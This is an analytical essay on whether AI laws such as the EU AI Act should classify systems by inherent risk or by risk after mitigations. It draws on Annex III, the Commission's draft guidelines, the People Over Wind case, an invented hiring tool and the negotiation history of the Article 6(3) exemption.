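# Should AI laws set risk thresholds without considering a system's mitigations?

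## What it means to classify a system before or after its mitigations

Many AI laws sort systems into classes and attach heavier duties to the classes that lawmakers consider more dangerous. Some set the threshold for a class by what a system is for, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and others by the amount of computing power used to train it. Either way, the threshold often leaves out what a particular developer has done to make its system safer. Critics consider this a basic mistake, while defenders think it is a large part of what makes a threshold useful.

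Counting a product's mitigations can change its risk class, and with it how much money and effort a company must spend on compliance. If the product is in a heavily regulated class, the company may have to document it, test it and manage its risks for as long as it stays on the market. If it falls just below that class, the company may have almost no obligations.

### Two kinds of risk and two kinds of threshold

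A mitigation is any measure that makes harm from a system less likely or less severe, such as having a person review its decisions, limiting who may use it, or adding a fail-safe that stops it when something goes wrong. In a hiring tool, a reviewer who catches wrongful rejections makes the harm less likely, while an appeal that puts a rejected applicant back in the running within a week makes it less severe. Inherent risk is the risk a system poses before accounting for its mitigations, and residual risk is what remains after accounting for them.

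The line between a system before and after its mitigations is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) reconstructs the logic of the European Union's AI law in two steps. Lawmakers first estimate the risk a system would pose without any regulatory intervention, then choose an intervention that reduces the risk to a level they accept. But a system without regulation may still have mitigations, because its developer may take precautions that no law requires. It can also be unclear whether a feature is a mitigation at all. If a tool ranks applicants but cannot reject anyone, one lawyer might call it a mitigated version of a tool that can, while another might call it a different product with a lower inherent risk. Any law that classifies systems without considering their mitigations therefore needs a way to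 tell which features belong to the system itself.

A classification threshold determines which systems fall under a set of duties, while an acceptance threshold determines whether the residual risk is low enough for someone to develop, sell or use the system. People easily confuse the two when they discuss "risk thresholds", which makes the disagreement look wider than it is. Mitigations have to count at the acceptance stage, because it would be absurd for a law to order a company to reduce its risks and then disregard the reduction. The dispute is over whether good mitigations should also be able to keep a system out of the class with heavier duties.

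The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses both thresholds. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* outlines its four tiers. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk AI systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for a list of sensitive uses, carry the heaviest duties short of prohibition. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject only to transparency duties, and most AI is subject to almost none. General-purpose models, which can serve many uses, follow a separate track based on capability, with training computation as one indicator. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For the listed uses, classification starts from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider gives for the system in its instructions,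 marketing and technical documents. Lawyers can call this pre-classification, because legislators assign kinds of system to a class before anyone has assessed an individual one. Providers of high-risk systems must then reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. Those duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

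### An invented hiring tool

In this invented example, a company sells software that screens job applications. The software wrongly rejects 400 of every 10,000 applicants. The company recommends that a human recruiter review each rejection, and in trials the recruiters catch 75% of the errors. With full review, 300 of the 400 applications would be reinstated, leaving 100 people wrongly rejected.

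Now suppose that recruiters at a busy employer review only 10% of cases. They see about 40 of the 400 errors and catch 30, so 370 people remain wrongly rejected. If the law puts a system in the heavy class when it wrongly rejects more than 200 applicants in 10,000, the tool belongs there based on its inherent risk (400) or its residual risk in actual use (370), but not based on the residual risk in the sales brochure (100).

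If recruiters review a share r of cases and catch 75% of the errors they see, the number of wrongful rejections left is 400 × (1 − 0.75 × r), which falls to the threshold of 200 when r is two thirds. The tool's legal class therefore depends on whether future customers will review more or less than two thirds of cases. Nobody can verify that when the tool is sold, because the provider does not control it and the first customer may not know it either. If one customer reviews more than two thirds and another reviews less, the same product has two classes. The class depends just as much on the catch rate. If tired recruiters catch fewer than half of the errors they see, the tool stays above the threshold even when they review every case.

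Even the inherent figure depends on the choice of unit. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on which event's probability one measures. The invented tool has a 4% chance of wrongly rejecting any given applicant, but if the errors are independent, an employer with 100 applicants has about a 98% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one. Any threshold that measures harm therefore needs a rule about units, whether or not it counts mitigations. A list of uses doesn't require measuring harm at all. The EU Act lists recruitment, so the hiring tool starts out as high-risk whether the figure is 400, 370 or 100, although an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk complicates this. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from the high-risk classification.

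### Who assesses the risk

Choosing a threshold also involves choosing who assesses the risk. *Rebuilding the pyramid* (Gasiola, 2025) distinguishes abstract from concrete risk assessment. A legislator assesses risk abstractly, from the general features of a type of system, so it cannot consider every capability of a specific product or the circumstances in which a customer will use it. A provider assesses risk concretely, by examining its own product. Because mitigations differ from product to product, counting them at the classification stage nearly always means relying on a concrete assessment.

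European law has used both methods. Dunn and De Gregorio, writing when the AI Act was still a proposal, contrasted its top-down scheme with the bottom-up approach of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The contrast is a matter of degree, because even the AI Act's list of banned practices requires some judgement about the particular system. For example, exploiting a person's vulnerabilities is illegal only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Gasiola thinks mixing the two methods can, in theory, correct mismatches left by the abstract assessment. It also makes the scheme more complicated and less transparent to the regulator.

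A legislator might have reason to leave out mitigations that lower only the probability of harm. The textbook measure of risk is expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its severity. An extreme harm with a tiny probability can therefore count as a minor risk. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act instead considers severity first and probability only afterwards. Probabilities are difficult to estimate, so a regulator may want to estimate them only where the harm would be serious. In the invented example, human review changes how often applicants are wrongly rejected, but not how serious it is to lose a job they should have been considered for, so it would not affect the initial sorting under a severity-first approach.

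### What risk regulation brings with it

Lists and case-by-case assessments are both forms of risk regulation. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the American law professor Margot Kaminski (2023) argues that lawmakers who treat the harms of AI as risks also import "policy baggage" from fields such as environmental law. She argues that risk regulation tends to assume that people will use a technology once someone has fixed it, and to neglect the option of not using it. It works best on harms that someone can count, and it usually offers nothing to the people it fails to protect. The light versions common in AI law also lack the feedback that lawsuits give. Risk regulation can also disguise policy decisions as technical ones. Her example is food safety regulators' use of a factor of one hundred to convert the results of animal studies into limits for humans, which looked scientific but was a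 policy decision.

Kaminski also distinguishes four models of risk regulation. The first involves quantifying risks and weighing costs against benefits. The second requires public bodies to disclose a project's expected effects before it starts, so that citizens can debate them. In the third, which has British roots, a regulator scores firms or activities by risk and directs its inspectors accordingly. The fourth is enterprise risk management, in which a company continually finds and reduces its own risks. She places the draft EU AI Act in the third model.

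Whether a classification should account for mitigations depends partly on its purpose. If the purpose is to help inspectors decide where to look, a rough score based on inherent risk is enough, and the inspectors can check a company's claims about its own mitigations. If the purpose is to get companies to manage risk well, residual risk is the natural thing to measure, and a threshold that ignores it seems perverse. Some of the disagreement over thresholds is probably about which of these purposes the law is meant to serve.

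### The case against fixed lines

The critics' best argument is that the harm a tool does depends on how its makers built it and how people use it, and a category such as "recruitment" captures little of either. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) object that the EU Act sorts risks broadly by area of application and lacks a clear method for assessing them in concrete situations. They would build scenarios of how a harm could occur and use them to judge its magnitude. On this view, a fixed threshold will include well-protected systems that do little damage and miss some dangerous ones. Gasiola reports that critics, including the consumer organisation BEUC, consider the Act's higher risk classes too narrow to cover every threat to fundamental rights.

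Such errors have larger consequences when the law uses sharp tiers. Kaminski notes general agreement that the harms of AI depend heavily on context, but criticizes nearly every scheme for applying one set of rules to all systems. The draft EU Act did use tiers, but she expected "cliff effects", meaning that a small difference between two systems produces a large difference in duties. If classification ignores mitigations, a provider just above a threshold cannot move to a lower tier by building better ones, so it has one less reason to build more than the law requires.

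Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's documents, from its 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. In the impact assessment, the Commission acknowledged that nobody could quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. If no calculation produced the list, it must have come largely from negotiation, and critics conclude that a question of evidence has become a contest over whose products the law covers.

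That last step is weaker than the others, because providers lack the same numbers. A provider that wants credit for its mitigations has to say how much they reduce the harm to privacy or equal treatment, and it faces the same measurement problem as the Commission did. Kaminski mainly objects to concealment, and a parliament that openly debates whether recruitment belongs on a list conceals less than a company or standards body that privately chooses the weights in a risk score.

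### The case for fixed lines

The defenders start from legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to tell in advance which rules apply to them. Gasiola quotes the legal scholar Johanna Chamberlain, who wants the categories to be "as clear as possible as soon as possible" so that businesses can plan. A provider of hiring software can read a list and know which rules apply before writing any code. If the class depended on residual risk, the provider would have to build and test the product first, and then guess how customers would use it. The provider in the invented example would learn its tool's class only after the tool was in use.

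A list is also easy to check. An official can verify an intended purpose by reading the instructions and the advertising. Verifying a residual risk requires estimating probabilities, which Gasiola and colleagues say may involve billions of records of use, extensive simulation, and tracing harms far downstream, such as the wider social effects of a CV-scoring tool. Small companies would find the cost hardest to bear. Equal treatment is another argument for a list. Gasiola links the abstract character of a legislator's assessment to the requirement that laws treat people equally. Because systems in the same class fall under the same rules, competitors selling the same kind of tool start with the same obligations, however much they can spend on consultants who will certify a low residual risk.

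The argument about gaming is the strongest, at least where providers would assess themselves. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation of risk gives the most convenient result. In one of their examples, a provider takes the observed frequency of a harm as its probability and then collects as little data as possible. If it observes no harms, it estimates the probability, and therefore the risk, as zero. The seller of the hiring tool could do this by never following up with the applicants the tool rejects. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make risk hacking harder but require even more measurement.

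Fixed lines do not fully provide the certainty and resistance to gaming that their defenders value. Certainty requires clear categories, but Gasiola finds that the AI Act currently lacks the clarity it needs, so some providers must either comply with rules that may not apply to them or risk a penalty. Providers can also still game the rules. The intended purpose is based on documents that the provider writes, and a provider can describe a screening tool as an "organiser" of applications. However, this description leaves a record that an official can compare with the advertising.

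Some mitigations are easier to verify than others. Human review is among the hardest, because it happens after the sale, on the employer's premises, and depends on the reviewer's attention. If the software has a technical limit, such as being unable to send a rejection until a recruiter has opened the applicant's file, an inspector can test that before the sale, so ignoring it when classifying the system is harder to defend. The 75% catch rate would still depend on whom the employer assigns to review the files and how many minutes they get for each one.

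## The EU list of high-risk uses

Under Article 6(2) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III. A hiring tool's starting class therefore doesn't normally change because recruiters are attentive or the software has a technical limit. A provider can claim an exemption for some systems that do only minor tasks. Otherwise, mitigations matter when the EU decides which uses to list and when a provider has to reduce a listed system's residual risk to an acceptable level.

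### Eight areas and the uses within them

Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Each area lists particular uses, and a system intended for any other use is not covered, even if it works in the same field. For example, the list includes software that sets the price of life or health insurance for individuals, but not software that prices car insurance. The employment entries cover systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications, and systems for managing workers.

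In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026, the European Commission interprets the list of uses as exhaustive, so an inspector cannot add a use because it resembles one already listed. Small differences in purpose can therefore determine whether a system is high-risk. Software that assesses companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk, but software that scores individual borrowers is, and so is a product that does both.

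The European Commission leaves providers little room to avoid the high-risk list by changing how they describe or divide a system. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the listed uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the provider's advertising promotes the excluded use. If a provider divides a hiring tool into modules that extract qualifications, score them and rank the applicants, the Commission counts the modules as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. It applies the same rule to AI agents that work together through linked actions.

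The provider makes this assessment before the system goes on sale, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities.

### Why adding a reviewer does not help

In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" under Article 6(2) and reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. Human involvement therefore does not affect classification at this step, so a system that filters job applications is classified the same way whether or not a recruiter checks its work. Article 14 of the Act then requires human oversight for every high-risk system. If a provider could avoid the high-risk class by promising oversight, Article 14 would no longer require that oversight.

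Under paragraph 71, however, the type and degree of human involvement can help a provider show that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory, which matters for the exemption in Article 6(3). But a provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", because what matters is the work left to the software. A tool that ranks applicants still does substantive work even if a recruiter has to approve the ranking.

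A provider could still contest the Commission's reasoning. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use", and compulsory human review looks like a condition of use. On that reading, a tool sold only for use with full review has a different purpose from one sold without that requirement. The Commission probably has the better argument, because Annex III lists filtering job applications without distinguishing supervised from unsupervised filtering, so both versions have a listed purpose. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

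The guidelines also appear unfinished. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. On 12 November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still based its advice to employers on the draft. There was no sign of adoption by early December.

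### A ruling about a wind farm cable

In an environmental case, the Court of Justice had already considered whether mitigations should count in a preliminary screening. Under the Habitats Directive, national authorities first screen a project near a protected site. If the project is likely to affect the site significantly, it needs a full "appropriate assessment" before it can go ahead. Coillte, Ireland's state forestry company, wanted to lay a cable connecting a wind farm to the grid. The works could have released sediment into rivers home to the Nore pearl mussel, a rare freshwater species. The screening found that the project did not need a full assessment, partly because of planned protective measures. A local group, People Over Wind, and the environmental campaigner Peter Sweetman challenged that finding.

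In *People Over Wind* (C-323/17, 2018), the Court held that a screening must not take account of measures intended to avoid or reduce a project's harmful effects on the site. It reasoned that anyone who relies on such measures already assumes the site would probably suffer a significant effect without them, and that probability triggers the full assessment. Deciding whether the measures will work also requires a full and precise analysis, which the Court said belongs in the assessment. It added that if developers could rely on their mitigations at the screening stage, the assessment would lose its purpose and they could bypass an essential safeguard. The Court also pointed to the public's right to take part in the procedure.

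The first reason applies to the hiring tool. A seller who says that recruiters will catch 75% of the wrongful rejections admits that the tool wrongly rejects some applicants. The second reason also applies, because nobody can confirm the 75% without examining how the recruiters work.

The ruling left open how to tell a mitigation from an ordinary part of the project. In *Eco Advocacy* (C-721/21, 2023), a case about drainage features in an Irish housing development, the Court allowed a screening to take account of features that reduce harm if they are standard in that kind of project, whatever their effect on the protected site. Under this test, a drain counts as a mitigation if it was added to protect a particular river, but not if every housing estate has one. The same test could separate a software feature added to obtain a lower risk classification from one found in every hiring tool,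 although no court has applied it to the AI Act.

Under habitat law, once a project has gone through the full assessment, the authority can approve it because its mitigations work. Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system can use good mitigations to satisfy its duties, but the duties continue for as long as the system is on the market. The Court in *People Over Wind* therefore had less reason to worry about overburdening a careful developer. Habitat screening also covers one project in one place, whereas Annex III classifies every product with a given purpose at once. The case supports postponing the evaluation of mitigations, but it doesn't support a closed list.

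### Mitigations when the EU changes the list

The Commission can amend Annex III through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. To add a use, it must find that the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. Article 7(2) of the AI Act lists criteria that the Commission must consider. Several concern the harm itself, such as how many people it could affect and whether they can realistically avoid the system. Others concern protection against harm, including how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, how easily someone can reverse the outcome, and how far existing EU law provides effective redress or effective measures to prevent or substantially minimise the risk.

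The Commission can consider human override when it assesses a kind of use, but a provider cannot consider it when classifying a single product. If EU law guaranteed every rejected applicant a quick appeal to a person, the Commission would have to take that into account when considering a new recruitment use. If one software company offered such an appeal voluntarily, its tool's classification would not change. This distinction makes sense for a general rule because a legal guarantee covers every applicant, while a voluntary appeal covers only one firm's customers and may be removed in the next update.

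Removing a use is harder. Article 7(3) requires the Commission to find that the systems no longer pose a significant risk and that the deletion would not reduce the overall level of protection in EU law. The second condition may be hard to meet, because taking a use off the list also removes the duties that the Act imposes. An industry that improved because of those duties could struggle to show that it no longer needs them. The European Commission notes that the Act requires an annual review of the list, but the review does not oblige the Commission to change anything.

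### What counts as an acceptable residual risk

The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process under Article 9. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks, estimates them for the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and adopts measures against them. Under Article 9(5), the residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The provider should first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add mitigation and control measures for those that remain, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Human review by the deployer can help with the remaining risks, but the provider must still fix errors that it can feasibly design out.

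The Act does not define "acceptable". Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino examined the problem in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), when the law was still a draft. The Commission had proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as possible" in light of the state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered that standard unworkable, especially if read narrowly, and thought it served neither proportionate regulation nor trustworthy AI. They preferred the Parliament's version, which required the residual risk to be "reasonably" judged acceptable. Drawing on negligence law and the EU's medical device rules, they took this to mean that a provider would weigh the size of a risk against the cost of reducing it further. They also wanted regulators to give detailed guidance and the people affected to have a say, because no technical method can determine how much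 risk others should bear.

Suppose the seller of the hiring tool could spend €100,000 on better training data and prevent 200 wrongful rejections, at €500 each. A second improvement would cost €1 million and prevent another 20, at €50,000 each. Both are technically feasible, so a feasibility standard would require the seller to make both. Under a reasonableness standard, it might be able to defend making only the first.

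The final wording allows either reading. Lawmakers replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible", which does not mention cost, and they did not keep the Parliament's "reasonably". However, Article 9 also refers to the "most appropriate" measures, and the general principle of proportionality in EU law weighs against requiring huge expenditure for tiny gains. The medical device rules allow a manufacturer to accept a risk that a device's benefits outweigh. Article 9 contains no such provision, so it is unclear whether a provider may defend an opaque system as more accurate than a transparent one.

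The word "acceptable" is even harder to apply to fundamental rights. Engineers are used to accepting a small probability that a component will fail, but it is much less clear how much unlawful discrimination would be acceptable, since the law normally forbids discrimination at any level. One way around this is for a provider to accept a small chance that a violation will occur without claiming permission to commit one. The provider still has to decide how small that chance must be.

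For most of the listed uses, the provider makes that decision itself, because outside bodies assess only some biometric systems before sale. Technical standards could narrow its discretion, and a provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). As of October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A market surveillance authority can challenge a provider's judgement later, but it currently has no agreed figure to measure that judgement against.

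Some deployers, including public bodies and companies that use AI for credit scoring, must also assess a system's effects in their own setting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these fundamental rights impact assessments until 15 January 2027. Deployers can use the assessments to record facts the provider cannot know, such as how many cases a particular office reviews, but the assessments do not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk.

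### A ban that depends on safeguards

The EU's AI Act does make the sale of some systems depend on their mitigations. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce such material, or if it could foreseeably and repeatably do so without significant modification and lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it. Two image generators with the same abilities can therefore differ in legal status because only one filters its output.

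The second situation involves an acceptance threshold, so it is consistent with Annex III, under which mitigations don't affect classification. Its mitigations are also easier to verify than a recruiter's review. An inspector can test an image generator by trying to make it produce the forbidden material, and a forbidden image is the same harm wherever someone generates it. The recitals to the 2026 amendment mention training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse, all of which an inspector can examine without visiting a customer. They also mention usage restrictions, but William Fry doubts that contractual terms alone would be enough.

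### The objections to a closed list

Critics of closed categories say they include some low-risk systems and miss some risky ones. A tool that finds duplicate records or polishes the language of a document can fall under Annex III because of where people use it, although it is unlikely to harm anyone. Its provider may qualify for the exemption, but must justify it and keep the documentation. A system used in health care may fall outside the high-risk class because it does not meet the legal definition of a medical device, even if patients rely on it.

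A list also affects who has to look for risks. Article 9 requires risk analysis only after the law has classed a system as high-risk. The provider of an unlisted system therefore has no duty under Article 9 to find out whether it is dangerous, while the provider of a listed one has to manage its risks even if a proper assessment would have found them minor. Under the list, a safer design also doesn't put a system in a lower class. A simple rule-based system that behaves predictably can be in the same class as a machine-learning system whose errors are hard to anticipate, as long as both count as AI and have the same purpose.

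Critics also question how lawmakers chose the eight areas. The criteria in Article 7(2) govern changes to the list, but neither the Act's recitals nor its accompanying documents explain how anyone applied them to the original entries. The Commission relied heavily on a public consultation that used closed questions with suggested answers, and it acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The Parliament and the Council then proposed further areas with little explanation. Recruitment and credit scoring may still belong on the list, but it is hard to say why it includes them and not car insurance.

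Novelli and colleagues also consider the Act's view of risk too static. They build their scenarios with a framework from the climate science literature, including Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports. It divides risk into four determinants: the hazard, the people exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the response. For the hiring tool, the hazard would be a wrongful rejection. Exposure would depend on how many people apply through the tool, and vulnerability on how easily they could find work elsewhere. The response would include the recruiters' reviews and any appeal.

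An assessor would also look at how the determinants affect one another. A tool used by one small employer exposes few people, and most of them can apply elsewhere. If every large employer in a town uses the same tool, more people are exposed and each is more vulnerable, because an applicant misjudged by one employer's tool may be misjudged by all of them. The assessor would then apply a proportionality test, asking whether the protection gained justifies the restriction on the provider. Mitigations are part of the response, so they count towards the size of the risk from the start. Novelli and colleagues present their method as a way to implement the Act, including by judging whether a risk is significant, so it need not replace the list entirely.

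This approach describes harm better than a category does. But as a classification threshold, it would have the same problem as residual risk in the invented example. The provider would have to choose a scenario before it knew its customers, and it would have an incentive to choose a small employer with attentive recruiters. The approach works better after classification, when a provider or deployer has a real setting to examine and is deciding what to do about a risk.

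The European Commission's first reply to the general objection concerns the single market. Because the AI Act applies directly across the Union, the Commission says, classification under Article 6(2) has the same effect in every member state, though it leaves national powers in fields such as education untouched. If mitigations could change a system's class, authorities in 27 countries would have to judge whether the same safeguards were good enough, and they would not always agree. The Commission also points out that a high-risk classification does not ban a system but requires its provider to assess and mitigate the risks, so a company with good mitigations has already done some of the work. The requirements also allow for differences between products. Article 14, for example, requires oversight measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

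That reply is a reasonably good answer to the objection that the list overburdens careful providers, although a small firm with a safe product must still pay fixed costs such as documentation and registration. It does not answer the objection that the list misses dangerous systems, since uniformity has little value if every member state leaves out the same harmful use. Lawmakers also did not need a closed list in order to ignore mitigations. They could have let authorities add a dangerous system by name, or written the categories more broadly, while still refusing to let a provider's mitigations exempt a system.

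### How much certainty the list gives

Companies may struggle to tell from the list whether their AI systems are high-risk, which weakens the argument that the list at least gives them clarity. In 2023 appliedAI, a Munich-based initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems under the draft law. The systems came from ordinary business functions such as human resources, marketing and purchasing. *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* reports that 18% were high-risk, 42% were not, and the remaining 40% could not be clearly classified.

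In a sample of 106, those shares come to about 19 high-risk systems, 45 not high-risk and 42 unclear. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases were classified. The Commission had estimated in its 2021 impact assessment that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. The unclear cases mostly concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety, where it was hard to tell which systems a category covered.

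appliedAI did not draw the systems at random from the market, so the shares do not estimate how many European systems are high-risk. It also works with companies that have an interest in clear and narrow rules. Most importantly, it used a draft of the Act. Lawmakers later changed the listed uses, added the exemption and required the Commission to give examples, so the share of unclear cases may be lower under the final Act. But the study did test real systems against the legal text, and two in five were unclear, which is a poor result for a method that its defenders value for its certainty.

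The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on the high-risk list, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The EU then postponed the high-risk duties. Lawmakers acknowledge in the recitals to the 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, that delays in setting up national governance and conformity assessment contributed to a heavier compliance burden than they expected. A company that began preparing in 2024 worked for two years without the official examples that were supposed to explain the list.

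Even the European Commission's draft examples leave it unclear whether software that scores sole traders' credit is high-risk. The Commission says that sole traders count as natural persons in their business activities, which suggests that it is. The next example is a system that scores the owner of a small business with no separate legal identity. The Commission concludes that this system does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. Both statements can be true if the type of data determines who is being evaluated, but the Commission does not explain why it should.

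Employment lawyers writing for Legal 500 also describe the test differently, telling employers that the draft's key consideration is how much influence a system actually has on decisions. Under paragraph 70, intended purpose alone determines whether a system is high-risk under Article 6(2). Influence becomes relevant when a provider claims the exemption, so the lawyers' summary may be good practical advice. But an employer following it would check how managers use the tool, while a provider following paragraph 70 would check how its own brochure describes the tool's purpose.

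The appliedAI result does not show that counting mitigations would have made classification clearer. appliedAI did not classify the same 106 systems by their residual risk, and nobody else seems to have done so. The results would probably have been less clear, since each system would have needed evidence about its safeguards as well as a reading of the law. Doubts about a category can also be settled for all providers together. Once the Commission or the Court decides whether software that scores a self-employed plumber is high-risk, every provider of such software has the answer. A finding that one lender's reviewers are careful enough would not show whether another bank's reviewers are.

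## The exemption from the EU list and how it was negotiated

Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system with a listed purpose stays out of the high-risk class only if it poses no significant risk of harm. The article describes four kinds of task that qualify for this exemption, such as putting documents into a standard format. The Commission's original proposal had no such exemption. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each wanted one but disagreed about its form, while companies and campaign groups pressed for opposite changes. The negotiation is a good test of the critics' claim that fixed thresholds end in political bargaining.

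### Three versions of one rule

Under the Commission's proposal of April 2021, every system with a purpose listed in Annex III was high-risk. The rule was easy to apply, but it did not distinguish between clerical software and software used to evaluate people. A program that filed job applications by date of arrival could have been classed as high-risk, like one that rejected applicants.

The governments adopted the Council's version unanimously in December 2022. It exempted a listed system if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. Their examples were translation for information and document management. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023) shows the wording of all three versions side by side. Spain prepared this note in September 2023 while it chaired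 the Council.

The Parliament's version, adopted in June 2023, would have made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify the national authority and give reasons, which could fit on one page. The provider could start selling at once, but the authority would have three months to object, and a provider that sold a misclassified system in the meantime would face a fine.

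The Council's test concerned the part a system's output played in a decision, while the Parliament's concerned the harm itself. Under the Parliament's version, a provider would have had to consider how severe, intense, probable and lasting the harm was, and how many people it could affect. The Parliament did not say explicitly that mitigations would count, but it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the probability of harm without considering them. The seller of the invented hiring tool could have argued that recruiters catch 75% of wrongful rejections and that the remaining risk was not significant, and an official would have had three months to check this. The same argument would probably have failed under the Council's version, because a recommendation to reject someone is not accessory to the decision, however carefully a recruiter reviews it.

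Spain's proposed compromise mostly followed the Council. Listed systems would be high-risk by default, and a provider could claim an exemption if its system met one of three conditions:

- it performed a narrow procedural task of low complexity;
- it confirmed or improved a minor factor in a human assessment without replacing the assessment;
- it performed a preparatory task for an assessment.

Systems that profiled people would always be high-risk. The Council had previously said only that profiling should not "typically" count as accessory. Providers would assess their own systems, document the result and register the system in an EU database. Instead of the three-month review, authorities could check systems already on the market, order corrections and fine providers that had misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

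Spain's note also records one remaining disagreement. The Parliament wanted looser conditions, to give providers more freedom in classifying their systems. This is surprising because its lead negotiators had begun by lengthening the list. They added systems intended for children and systems that political parties use to influence votes, according to Agence Europe's *Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as high risk*. The two positions may be connected, since a longer list covers more harmless software and makes an exemption more useful, but this is an inference from the order of events.

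### What companies and campaigners wanted

Industry groups wanted to narrow the high-risk class. In July, CCIA Europe (2023), a technology trade association, asked negotiators to reserve the strictest rules for genuinely high-risk uses and to keep an exemption for providers of general-purpose systems that prohibited such uses. In October, DOT Europe (2023), which represents large internet companies, objected to the rule on profiling and wanted profiling to count as high-risk only when it had significant legal effects on individuals. Under that change, a system that profiled job applicants to rank them might not have been classed as high-risk, depending on what counted as a legal effect.

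Campaign groups wanted no exemption. AlgorithmWatch's *Statement with 118 organizations* objected that a company subject to the law could "unilaterally decide whether or not it should apply to them". The signatories asked for the Commission's original rule to be restored. Amnesty International published the same appeal.

The campaigners and the companies both said they wanted legal certainty. The campaigners meant a rule that providers could not argue their way out of, while the companies meant an assurance that harmless products would stay outside the high-risk class. The Commission's 2021 rule provided the certainty the campaigners wanted but not the assurance the companies wanted. An exemption can provide some of that assurance, but only if its conditions are clear enough for a provider to apply without relying on a lawyer's guess.

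Neither side got its main request. The final Act includes an exemption, which the campaigners opposed, but denies it to every system that profiles natural persons, a restriction DOT Europe opposed. The outcome alone therefore does not show that industry wrote the rule.

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) that lobbying by large technology companies and member states weakened much of the Act and contributed to its reliance on self-certification. She calls the exemption an "assessment-based loophole" with vague and far-reaching conditions. She finds it unusual that providers can sell a system as soon as they have assessed it themselves, because EU law often requires central approval before a product goes on sale. She is more careful about the cause of that choice, writing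 that lobbying might explain it but that this "remains speculative".

Her caution is justified, because the successive drafts show what each institution proposed but not who persuaded it. Governments had their own reasons to want fewer systems classified as high-risk, since they use many of the listed systems themselves and have to pay the inspectors.

### The legal service's paper

The negotiators met on 2 and 3 October 2023 but did not agree on the exemption. The Council of the European Union (2023), in a further note under the same title, called the talks "inconclusive" and planned to try again on 24 October. Before that date, Parliament's own lawyers criticised the exemption in what the news site Euractiv reported as a "damning" opinion. According to Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act*, Parliament's leading negotiators kept the exemption in their revised text anyway.

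The opinion had less formal weight than that report suggested. Alexander Schmalenberger asked for a copy under the EU's rules on access to documents, and the correspondence is public in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’* (Schmalenberger, 2023). The Parliament replied that its Legal Service had not adopted a formal opinion. The Parliament had found and then published one informal document from the service, a "non-paper" dated 13 October on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III. The negotiators had therefore received a warning from their lawyers, but they had not overruled an official legal position.

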